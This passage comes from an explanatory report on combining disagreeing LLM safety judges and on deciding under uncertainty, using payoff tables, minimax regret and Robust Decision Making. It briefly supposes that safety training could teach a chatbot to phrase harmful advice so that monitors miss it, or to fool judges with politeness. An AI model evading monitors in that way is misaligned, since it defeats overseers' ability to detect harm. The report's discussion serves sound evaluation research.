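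(0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.15) × (0.8/0.1) × (0.5/0.975) = 6.2

which is a probability of 86%. The same arithmetic lets one very good judge overrule two poor ones. If harmful and harmless responses are equally common, a judge who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 behind its label, while two dissenters who are each right 60% of the time have only 1.5², or 2.25 to 1.

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the judges' errors are independent. If they are, 72 of the 200 harmful responses and about 12 of the 800 harmless ones would get the pattern "A and B flag, C passes", so a response with that pattern would have a 72 in 84, or 86%, probability of being harmful. But suppose A and B both misread long discussions of a dangerous subject as compliance, so that all 80 of B's false alarms fall on responses that A also flags. Then about 78 harmless responses would get the pattern, and the true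 probability would be 72 in 150, or 48%. The method would still give 86%, even with the right error rates for every judge. In practice its error rates would also be wrong, because treating agreement between A and B as truth would make C appear to miss a lot of harm.

In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple vote on the main dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on one other (89.5% against 88.7%). As a remedy, *CARE* (2026) proposes modelling the hidden influences that all the judges share, such as a liking for long or formal answers. Kohli doubts that any such method can help much when the judges' mistakes coincide as often as they did in these tests, but did not test CARE.

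A company that uses the Dawid–Skene method should also run it separately on each arm. A single run assumes that each judge's error rates are the same with and without the extra training, and differential judge error breaks that assumption.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose that k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of their errors then has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average for m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective number of judges:

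m = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The correlations among real models are high. Kohli's nine judges had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Rewording their instructions hardly changed the correlation, and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

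*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same thing on safety data. The judges chose the better response in each of 300 pairs. The last column counts ties as wrong.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66.3% |
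| Three Gemini models | 3 | 65% | 0.32 | 1.82 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models and five open ones | 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were the most accurate individually, but they were wrong on the same pairs so often that their majority vote was less accurate than their average member. With 300 pairs, each figure in the last column has a standard error of almost three points, so the ranking of the panels is uncertain. The correlation of 0.60 is better established, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.68. Using judges from three companies therefore does little to guarantee that their errors are independent.

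The effective number measures how much evidence a panel supplies, but it is a poor guide to how often the panel is right. On a test of general preferences, the same three models had an effective number of only 1.41 judges, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel had an effective number of 3.83 and was right 91.5% of the time. The pattern of errors also matters. On that test, the ten-judge panel's majority was wrong on 319 pairs, and removing one cluster of judges with similar errors would have corrected 104 of them. That count doesn't subtract any correct majorities that the removal would have made wrong. An evaluator needs some trusted labels to find such a cluster.

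Correlation between judges also affects significance tests. Hossain and colleagues analyzed 1,000 votes by ten judges on 100 pairs. They got a z-score of 2.03 when they treated each vote as a separate observation, but 1.52 when they treated each pair as a single observation. The company has 6,000 labels from its three judges, but they cover only 2,000 responses, so its error bars should be based on the 2,000 responses.

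*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) shows that the correction works well for panels that use one model repeatedly. On two datasets, predictions that assumed independence typically missed the panel's accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation missed by less than one.

### Averaging the estimated effects

Researchers who combine estimates often weight each one by 1/s², where s is its standard error. For the extra training stage, this gives a combined estimate of −4.1 points, with judge C receiving 43% of the weight. C's standard error is the smallest only because C flags few responses, which is no reason to trust C's estimate more.

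A random-effects average allows for real differences between judges. It treats each estimate as the sum of an average effect across judges, the judge's deviation from it, and sampling error. The variance of the deviations, τ², is roughly the variance of the three estimates minus their average sampling variance, or 31 − 3 = 28. Each estimate then gets a weight of 1/(s² + τ²), where s² is its sampling variance. Since τ² is much larger than any of the sampling variances, the weights are nearly equal and the weighted average is −4.9, close enough to the plain mean of −5 that the plain mean can be used instead.

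The uncertainty around −5 depends on why the company chose these judges. If it regards A, B and C as a sample of the judges it could have used, the standard error is 5.6/√3, or 3.2 points. With only three judges, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about −19 to +9. If a contract names A, B and C as the judges that count, the only uncertainty comes from the requests and responses. The standard error is then between 1.0 and 1.7 points, depending on how strongly the errors in the three estimates are correlated. A standard error of 1.0 gives an interval of −7.0 to −3.0, and 1.7 gives −8.4 to −1.6.

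The wide interval is for the average effect across all suitable judges, while the narrow one is for the average that these three judges would find if the company tested many more requests of the same kind. A company making a general claim about safety needs the wide interval, and should say that its data are compatible with anything from a large improvement to a moderate deterioration. A customer who plans to use a single new judge faces even more uncertainty, with an interval from about −33 to +23.

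The wide interval would narrow with more judges, but barely with more requests. Nine judges with the same mean and spread would give an interval of about −9 to −1, if the company drew them independently from the population. Shared errors are most harmful here, because if every available judge mistakes a polite tone for safety, the estimates may cluster tightly around the wrong value. Under a single definition of harm, the training has one true effect, and the judges' average equals it only if their errors cancel out.

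### Pooling experts' probabilities

Suppose the company asks two experts how likely it is that the extra stage makes the chatbot safer in ordinary use. One answers 50% and the other 98%. A linear pool averages the probabilities and gives 74%. A logarithmic pool with equal weights takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 and 49, so their geometric mean is 7 and the pooled probability is 87.5%.

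With a linear pool, unlike a logarithmic one, the answer depends on whether the company combines the experts' opinions before or after updating on new evidence. For example, a further test might give a result that both experts consider seven times as likely if the training does not work. The first expert's odds would then fall to 1/7 (12.5%) and the second's to 7 (87.5%), and both pools would give 50%. If the company instead pooled the experts' original answers and then updated on the result, the logarithmic pool would still give 50%, but the linear pool would give 29%.

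In a logarithmic pool, one expert who answers 0% forces the pooled probability to zero, whatever the others answer. A linear pool is therefore safer when some experts may be badly overconfident.

Neither pool accounts for experts having different evidence. If two experts start from even odds and each reaches 80%, both pools give 80%. That is sensible if they read the same report, but if each ran an independent test, their odds should be multiplied, as for independent judges, which gives 94%. The company should therefore ask the experts what evidence they used before they talk to each other, because experts who agree after a discussion may be copying each other.

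### Agreement beyond chance

Before combining labels, an evaluator can check how well the judges agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of labels that match, but this is misleading when one label is very common. Two judges who call 95% of responses safe, choosing at random, will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha adjust for this:

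corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) makes the case for this correction. Six models judged 356 responses. Most of the requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and 56 involved more obvious harms such as violence. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, first in English and then in translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

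| English responses | Raw agreement on safety | Krippendorff's alpha | Chance agreement implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 | 75% |
| Violence and other obvious harms | 92% | 0.60 | 80% |

Random labelling with the same mix of answers would match the judges' 74% agreement about advice, so that figure alone doesn't show that they were consistent. Results were much the same in Arabic, Hindi and Telugu. For the obvious harms, alpha was highest in French (0.61) and lowest in Telugu (0.42).

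Alpha can be low even when judges almost always agree, because a few disagreements can lower it sharply when nearly every label is the same. The judges agreed 99.8% of the time in English on whether the model had refused to give advice, yet alpha was only 0.40. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the agreement rate and alpha. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judges were right. All the responses also came from one model.

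Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. When one of six judges labels a response differently from the other five, 5 of the 15 pairs of judges disagree, so a single judge with a different standard can lower raw agreement to 67%.

### When to keep the results apart

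A vote of five to one against Claude Haiku 4.5 would decide the label, but not whether a chatbot should assess someone's credit or visa application. That disagreement is about values, and a majority of language models has no special authority to resolve it. Averaging is no better, because if one judge counts any risky advice as harmful and another counts only advice that leads to injury, the average of their rates measures neither kind of harm. The company should report a result for each definition and let readers use the one they accept.

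Opposite effects are another reason not to combine results, since a benefit in English and a harm in Chinese can cancel out in the average. A random-effects analysis shows that the effects vary, through a large τ², but anyone deploying the chatbot needs to know in which language it does harm.

A dissenter may also know more than the majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of them. When models were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong option.

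This argument is easy to abuse, because anyone can call the judge they favour better informed. The company should defer to a judge for a reason it could have known before seeing that judge's result, such as higher accuracy on human-labelled responses from both arms, or access to information that the other judges lack. If judge C could run the code in a response and A and B could only read it, C's finding of no improvement on requests for malware would deserve more weight than both of theirs.

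### Sending split decisions to people

Many evaluators accept a panel's verdict when its members agree and ask people to decide the other cases. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a rule for safety-critical work, such as sorting patients by urgency after operations. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that handle sound and video, uses five judges and sends every three-to-two split to manual review. These splits made up 8.3% to 11.6% of cases, depending on the question.

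On the harder material Kohli used, at least one of the nine judges dissented on 681 of the 1,000 items. Under the rule, people would have had to review all of these, about two thirds of the data, and would have caught about 251 of the majority's 280 errors (90%). The other 29 errors were on items where all nine judges agreed, which gives an error rate of 9.1% on unanimous items, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

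Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to find such errors without human labels. Their risk score rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers predict, and when verdicts are sensitive to changes such as swapping the order of two answers. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the panel was wrong 34.3% of the time. In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best of four simpler scores. The score is useful for deciding which items people should read first, but many of the low-risk labels were still wrong.

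Human reviewers cannot settle every case. *Omni-SafetyBench* compared the majority verdict of its judge models with the judgments of a three-person panel on 500 responses and found 39 disagreements about harm. It attributed only five to clear errors by the models. The other 34 mostly concerned borderline severity or cultural context. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that people recorded far more safety events than the judge models in telecom conversations, which is a good argument for human oversight. But in at least one retail comparison, whether people or models recorded more depended on which annotator was used.

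Reviewing only the split decisions can also bias the estimated effect of an intervention. If the extra training gives the chatbot a polite style that fools all three judges, the errors will be unanimous, so nobody will review them, and they will occur mainly in the trained arm. The company should also review a random sample of the unanimous responses from each arm. If it reviews every split decision and one in ten of the unanimous ones, it can count each reviewed unanimous response ten times and get an unbiased estimate of the rate its reviewers would report for the whole arm.

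### How many people should label each response

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a fixed number of human labels between more items and more raters per item. It uses a simulator built from real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar subjects. The simulator compares a model whose answers follow the same distribution as people's with one whose answers include random noise, and calculates how reliably a test detects that the first is better.

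The best way to divide ratings between conversations and raters depends on the metric. With chatbot safety ratings, a metric that uses only the majority label needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per conversation. A metric that compares the full range of opinion needed 500 ratings, with 80 people rating each conversation. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that capturing disagreement often takes more than ten. However, 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. That may be enough to distinguish two simulated models, but a real safety test with six requests would miss most kinds of harm.

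The simulator also treated every rating as independent, although in practice one person rates many items and may be strict or lenient throughout. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this and found that tests need more data. For toxic comments, the number of ratings needed for the majority-label metric rose from 500 to 2,500. For chatbot safety, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on one measure of the range of opinion.

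The company mainly wants to know how much the share of harmful responses changed. Labeling a new response improves that estimate more than labeling an old one again, so the company should spread most of its labels across different responses and use many raters. With 1,000 labels, it could have people label 800 responses once, 400 from each arm, and have 20 people label each of ten borderline responses. It could use the first set to estimate the effect and the second to check whether its definition of harm is clear enough for people to apply it the same way.

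## How to decide when the disagreement remains

Suppose the company in the invented example has paid for as many human labels as it can afford, but its judges still disagree about the extra training stage and nobody can show that any of them is at fault. The company still has to decide whether to use the stage when training its next chatbot.

Reporting a finding and making a decision require different standards of evidence. Someone reporting a finding can say that the answer is unknown, and readers may use the report for purposes the writer never considered, so it makes sense to ask for strong evidence. The company can't postpone its choice, because leaving the stage out is also a choice. How much evidence it needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

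The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, criticises philosophers and statisticians for assuming that a scientist must either accept or reject a hypothesis. If several hypotheses fit the evidence, a decision maker can keep them all and look for an action that is reasonable given all of them.

### Two decisions on the same evidence

Suppose the extra training could work, do nothing or backfire, for example by teaching the model to give harmful advice in language that monitors miss. Decision theorists call these three possibilities states of nature.

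The company first considers adding the stage to a chatbot it will release anyway. The table gives each option's payoff in arbitrary units, compared with leaving the stage out. If the training does nothing, the company still pays for it and users face some needless refusals, so the payoff is −2. An option's regret is how far its payoff falls below the best payoff available in the same state.

| Option | Works | Does nothing | Backfires | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
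|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the stage | +8 | −2 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The company also has a more capable model that it considers too dangerous to release without better safeguards. It could rely on the extra training and release that model too.

| Option | Works | Does nothing | Backfires | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, relying on the stage | +5 | −50 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
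| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In both tables, each option does better than the other in at least one state. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, but that rule doesn't eliminate either option here. They disagree about how to choose among the options that remain.

### Expected value

The oldest method, which dates from the 1700s, is to give each state a probability, multiply each payoff by its state's probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. If the company thinks the training has a 60% chance of working, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of backfiring, adding it has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 5, or +3.7. Relying on it has an expected value of −18.

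If the company rules out a backfire, adding the stage is worthwhile when the probability p that it works satisfies 8p > 2(1 − p), which means p must exceed 20%. Relying on the stage is worthwhile when 5p > 50(1 − p), which means p must exceed about 91%. The two experts from the earlier example, who put the chance of success at 50% and 98%, would both add the stage but disagree about relying on it. Their pooled probability was 74% or 87.5%, depending on the method, and neither is high enough to justify the release.

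The main objection is that people may have no good way to agree on the probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025) raise this objection about surveys in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing that researchers often have little credible basis for the probabilities they assign to theories about the people who didn't respond.

If an analyst gives every state the same probability, the result depends on how the analyst divides the states. With three equally likely states, adding the stage has an expected value of (8 − 2 − 5)/3, or about +0.3. If the analyst instead lists two ways for the training to backfire, each with a payoff of −5, and treats all four states as equally likely, the expected value falls to −1 and the recommendation changes without any new evidence about the training.

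### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, a criterion that needs no probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of adding the stage is −5 and the worst outcome of leaving it out is 0, so maximin favors leaving it out. It also rules out releasing the riskier model.

In his 1951 review of Wald's book, Leonard Savage objected that considering only the worst case is too pessimistic. Under maximin, we would still reject the extra stage if the benefit when it works were 8,000 instead of 8, or if the harm from a backfire were 0.1 instead of 5. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, similarly criticizes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

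Maximin can also give a different answer when the company measures the same consequences from another starting point. Suppose the training works only if the chatbot has a serious problem for it to fix. Without the stage, the chatbot's harm is scored at −10 in that state and −1 in each of the other two. With the stage, the totals are −2, −3 and −6. The worst total is now −6 with the stage and −10 without it, so under maximin the company adds the stage. The company should therefore count the harm the chatbot already does before it calls leaving the stage out the cautious option.

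### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative was minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the company leaves out a stage that would have worked, its regret is 8. If it adds the stage and the training backfires, its regret is 5. Under minimax regret, the company therefore adds the stage. It also holds back the riskier model, because the largest regret from releasing that model is 60 and the largest from holding it back is 5.

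When the alternative is worth 0 in every state, the rule is to adopt the intervention if its largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. Measuring from a different baseline doesn't change the result, because regret compares options only within the same state.

But regret depends on which options are available. Suppose the company also considers removing some similar training that the chatbot already has. This would score −3 if such training works, +1 if it does nothing and +5 if it backfires. Leaving everything unchanged still has a maximum regret of 8. The maximum regret from adding the stage rises to 10, because if the training backfires, the company loses 5 when it could have gained 5. Removing the old training has a maximum regret of 11, so the company wouldn't choose it. But considering it changes the decision from adding the stage to leaving everything unchanged. A committee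 member who opposes adding the stage could exploit this by proposing an option that nobody wants.

Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses the states' probabilities, so the choice under either rule depends on which states are listed. If someone adds a severe backfire with a loss of 20, a company using minimax regret would leave the stage out, however unlikely the backfire is. The company therefore needs a reason, from evidence or theory, for each state it includes.

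Dominitz and Manski don't regard any of the three criteria as more sensible than the others. The company can avoid choosing among them in the second decision, because it would refuse the release under both maximin and minimax regret, and also under expected value unless confidence in the training is very high. In the first decision, the criteria lead to different choices. Under maximin, the company would leave the stage out solely because of the possible loss of 5, which seems a poor reason to give up a possible gain of 8 unless that loss would be intolerable.

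### Adding a safeguard and relying on it

The same intervention can be worth adding to a chatbot but not good enough to justify releasing it. If the training cannot backfire, the company needs only a 20% chance that it works to add it, but a 91% chance to rely on it for a release. The thresholds differ, even with the same evidence, because the consequences of failure differ. If an added safeguard fails, the company has wasted some money and inconvenienced users, but the chatbot is otherwise much as it would have been. If the company released the chatbot because of the safeguard, its failure exposes people to a danger they would not otherwise have faced.

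A request to "approve" the training is therefore incomplete until the company says what it will do differently as a result. It helps to ask what the company would do if the training turned out to have no effect. The company is relying on the training if it would then cancel the release, give fewer users access, or keep a filter it plans to remove. If it would still release the same system with the same protections, the training is an additional safeguard.

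An addition can gradually become something the company relies on. Engineers may remove an expensive monitor because the trained model seems safe, or managers may release a more capable model with the same safeguards. After such a change, the payoffs in the first table no longer apply, and the company should make the decision again with the second kind of table. Otherwise, evidence that was good enough for an inexpensive precaution could be used to support a dangerous release.

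### Partial adoption and staged rollouts

The company may be able to give the extra training to some users' chatbots and not others. Suppose it considers only two states, in which the training works or backfires, and gives the trained version to a fraction d of users. If the training works, the regret is 8(1 − d), from the users who didn't get it. If it backfires, the regret is 5d, from those who did. The maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal:

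8(1 − d) = 5d, so d = 8/13, or about 62%

The maximum regret is then about 3.1, compared with 5 for giving the training to everyone and 8 for giving it to no one. Adding back the third state, in which the training has no effect, does not change this result, because the regret in that state is only 2d. The maximin choice is still to give the training to no one.

Manski gives a general formula for dividing a population between two treatments. If treatment A's average outcome lies between L(A) and U(A), and treatment B's lies between L(B) and U(B), minimax regret gives B to the fraction

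[U(B) − L(A)] / {[U(B) − L(A)] + [U(A) − L(B)]}

If A is leaving the stage out, worth exactly 0, and B is adding it, worth between −5 and +8, this again gives 8/13. Manski compares the approach to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Dividing the population between treatments limits the error in either direction, whereas giving everyone the same treatment risks a large one.

A staged rollout can serve this purpose only if gains and losses grow roughly in proportion to the number of users. That may be true of bad medical advice, where each user's conversation mostly affects that user. It's much less likely to be true of help with a cyberattack, where one successful user can harm millions of people. By the same calculation, the riskier model should be released to 5/65, or about 8%, of users. But if the danger comes from a handful of determined attackers, this recommendation is worthless,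 because 8% of users could do nearly all the damage.

Manski's formula also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't change another's outcome. If malicious users can keep opening accounts until they get the version without the extra training, that version will receive most of their requests, and giving 62% of users the version with the training will provide much less than 62% of the training's benefit.

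The division reduces maximum regret even if the company learns nothing from it. If the rollout assigns users at random, it also provides evidence about whether to extend or withdraw the training. Using a rollout this way works only if the company can detect a problem and reverse the change before much harm occurs.

### What the evidence leaves open

The list of states of nature should reflect what the company knows. Economists say that data "identify" a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it exactly. Judge C's disagreement with A and B is an identification problem, because even a million more responses would not reveal which judge is right. In such cases, the data and credible assumptions may still narrow the answer to a range, and economists then call the quantity "partially identified." In Manski's approach, the states of nature are the possible values in this range.

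Missing data are the simplest example. Suppose the company's software could read only 95% of judge A's verdicts in each arm, and that the reported 30% and 20% are shares of those it could read. If nothing is known about the other 5%, the rate A would have reported is between 28.5% and 33.5% without the extra stage and between 19% and 24% with it, so the reduction could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.5 points. Many analysts would report exactly 10 points by assuming that the unreadable verdicts resemble the readable ones, which would be wrong if, say, long harmful answers tend to produce garbled verdicts.

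Dominitz and Manski describe a more extreme case, a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald Trump for US president, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. With no assumptions about the rest, the poll shows only that Trump's support was between 0.7% and 99.4%. A pollster who reports 54.4% relies almost entirely on the assumption that the people who didn't answer were like those who did.

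The same reasoning applies to a judge's errors. Suppose the company knows that judge A flags 90% of harmful responses in each arm, and that its false-positive rate in each arm is between 2.5% and 15%. Ignoring sampling error, the correction formula from the discussion of judge errors then gives these ranges for the true reduction.

| Assumption about judge A's false-positive rates | Possible true reduction (points) |
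|---|---|
| Each can be anywhere from 2.5% to 15% | 0 to 24.8 |
| They also differ by at most 5 points | 7.3 to 18.3 |
| They are also equal | 11.4 to 13.3 |

The last assumption gives a precise answer, but it is false if the training changed the model's tone in a way that affects the judge. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The assumption in the middle row, known as bounded variation, is a compromise. The company would need evidence for the limit of 5 points, such as human labels for some responses from each arm.

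Combining several sources can narrow a range more than using any one alone. Manski imagines three clinicians whose data place their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6.

The company can combine results from different judges in the same way. Suppose judge C catches half of harmful responses and has a false-positive rate between 2% and 9% in each arm. Its labels are then consistent with anything from an 11.1-point reduction to a 15.6-point increase. Under the weakest assumption about judge A, the reduction was between 0 and 24.8 points, so only reductions of 0 to 11.1 points are consistent with both judges. The seemingly contradictory estimates of −10 and +1 are compatible once the company accounts for its uncertainty about the judges' errors. If the ranges had not overlapped,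 at least one of the assumptions would have been wrong.

On these assumptions, the company can drop the possibility that the training increases harmful compliance, although the training might still backfire in a way that neither judge measures. With only "works" and "does nothing" left, the maximum regret from adding the stage falls from 5 to 2. Relying on the stage is still a bad choice under minimax regret, because the range includes zero, so a loss of 50 is still possible.

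Dominitz and Manski apply this view to artificial superintelligence. They regard intelligence in decision making largely as the ability to draw up a realistic list of possible states of the world, one that neither assumes knowledge nobody has nor ignores credible information. They doubt that AI systems based on today's machine learning will do this better than people when data are missing. In the published machine learning research they found, researchers usually fill gaps with artificial values, assuming that the missing cases resemble observed ones that are otherwise similar. They found no studies that used weaker assumptions, which would give a range.

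Dominitz and Manski's argument shows that a larger dataset does not solve an identification problem for any analyst, human or machine. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, since common practice in machine learning research is limited evidence of what an AI system could do when asked to question an assumption or design a study to test it. They allow that a future form of AI might find an approach that people can't now imagine.

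### Robust Decision Making

The tables above have three states and two options. Long-range planners face many more, and they often need a computer model to work out the payoffs. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making for this situation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a method for deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities.

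The usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. Robust Decision Making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the choices open to them and the main uncertainties.
2. They propose one or more strategies, often starting with the current plan.
3. Analysts use a computer model to run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
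4. Statistical software finds the combinations of conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.
5. The participants revise the strategies to deal with those conditions, run them again and compare what each one costs and protects against.

Lempert and colleagues give an example from Southern California. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler, adopted a 25-year plan that would raise its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change. Starting in 2007, RAND tested it in 200 futures with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. The agency considered the plan a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

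The analysts then looked for what those 120 futures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of precipitation reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. Managers who disagreed about whether the climate would change could still agree that the plan would fail under this combination.

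Making the plan adaptive brought the largest improvement. The agency would take the same first steps, compare its expected supply and demand every five years, and invest further if the gap grew too large. This alone cut failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with early investments in recycling and in storing water for dry years, which cut failures to 25. A fixed plan with every available improvement would have failed even less often, but it was harder to carry out.

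The plan failed in 25 of the 200 futures, but that proportion depends on which futures the analysts included, just as the share of specifications that support a claim depends on which specifications they included. It therefore shouldn't be read as a 12.5% chance of failure. Comparing the plans is more informative, because all of them faced the same 200 futures.

Checking many assumptions can also reverse a conclusion. In 2007, before the US Congress renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about those payments.

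Planners can combine this kind of analysis with minimax regret. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy, found the best emissions policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy chosen by weighting all the models equally did so nearly thirty years later.

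The difference arose because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount caused, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. Minimax regret therefore favoured strong action on emissions, just as it favours adding the training stage but not relying on it. Each of these choices avoids the mistake with the larger possible regret.

### Testing the training decision in many futures

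The company can try a small version of this method with its own payoff tables by testing every combination of probabilities for the three states, in steps of ten percentage points. Adding the stage has a positive expected value in 32 of the 66 combinations. Relying on it has a positive expected value in only one, where the training is certain to work.

Adding the stage is worthwhile in every combination except those where its chance of working is 20% or less, or where that chance is 30% and the chance of a backfire is at least 40%. Two managers who put the chance of success at 40% and 90% therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement to make this decision, however likely they think a backfire is.

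The company could then revise its strategy by adding the stage, reviewing it a quarter of the way through its planned use and withdrawing it if it isn't working. Suppose the review lowers the payoff by 1 unit and always reaches the right conclusion, and that losses build up evenly over time. The payoffs become +7 if the training works, −1.5 if it does nothing and −2.25 if it backfires. The maximum regret is 2.25, compared with 3.1 for giving the training to 62% of users, and the expected value is positive in 39 of the 66 combinations instead of 32.

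A real review would make mistakes, and if it used only judge A, it could repeat the error it was supposed to catch. A review would also help much less with the decision to release the riskier model. If an attacker uses that model to cause a disaster in its first week, withdrawing it later limits only future losses.

### How far AI policy has adopted these methods

Several writers have proposed methods for making AI policy under deep uncertainty. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests simulating governments, companies and users as separate agents and testing policies in tens of thousands of scenarios. It outlines models for fairness and existential risk, which it calls rough and preliminary, and reports no results from a working model.

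*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to organise a range of scenarios instead of planning for one predicted date. It also suggests triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. These triggers would work like the water agency's checks every five years, provided someone measured them and had agreed in advance what to do.

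The most developed attempt is a pilot study by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They asked which abilities a government would need across many different AI crises. Their scenarios cover four dangers: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each danger, they varied three either-or conditions, such as whether the harm was intended, giving eight combinations. They chose the scenarios for variety and did not assign them probabilities.

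For each scenario, the researchers judged whether each government capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others. They then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without serious side effects, and another counted only those in which it would be decisive.

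Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or near the top under most of the rules. If that pattern held in a full study, a government could start building these two capabilities before its officials agreed on how cautious to be. The exception to this pattern was the rule that counted only decisive effects. Mobilising institutions had a decisive effect in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system had one in 32%, the highest share for any capability.

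The pilot is too small to guide spending. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings itself instead of asking a large panel of experts. The rankings also depend on the choice of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point to an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards that threat.

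The pilot also leaves out the part of Robust Decision Making that helped the water agency most. It rates capabilities by judgement, without a model that calculates how a strategy would perform in each future, so it can't be used to find the combination of conditions in which a strategy fails and then test a revised one. Building such a model for a safety intervention would require estimates of how much harm a given reduction in harmful compliance prevents, how quickly attackers adapt and how often a monitor catches harmful compliance that training didn't prevent. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the method's effectiveness still needs more extensive evaluation, so AI developers who adopt it should also record whether it leads to better decisions.

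## What overly strict requirements cost

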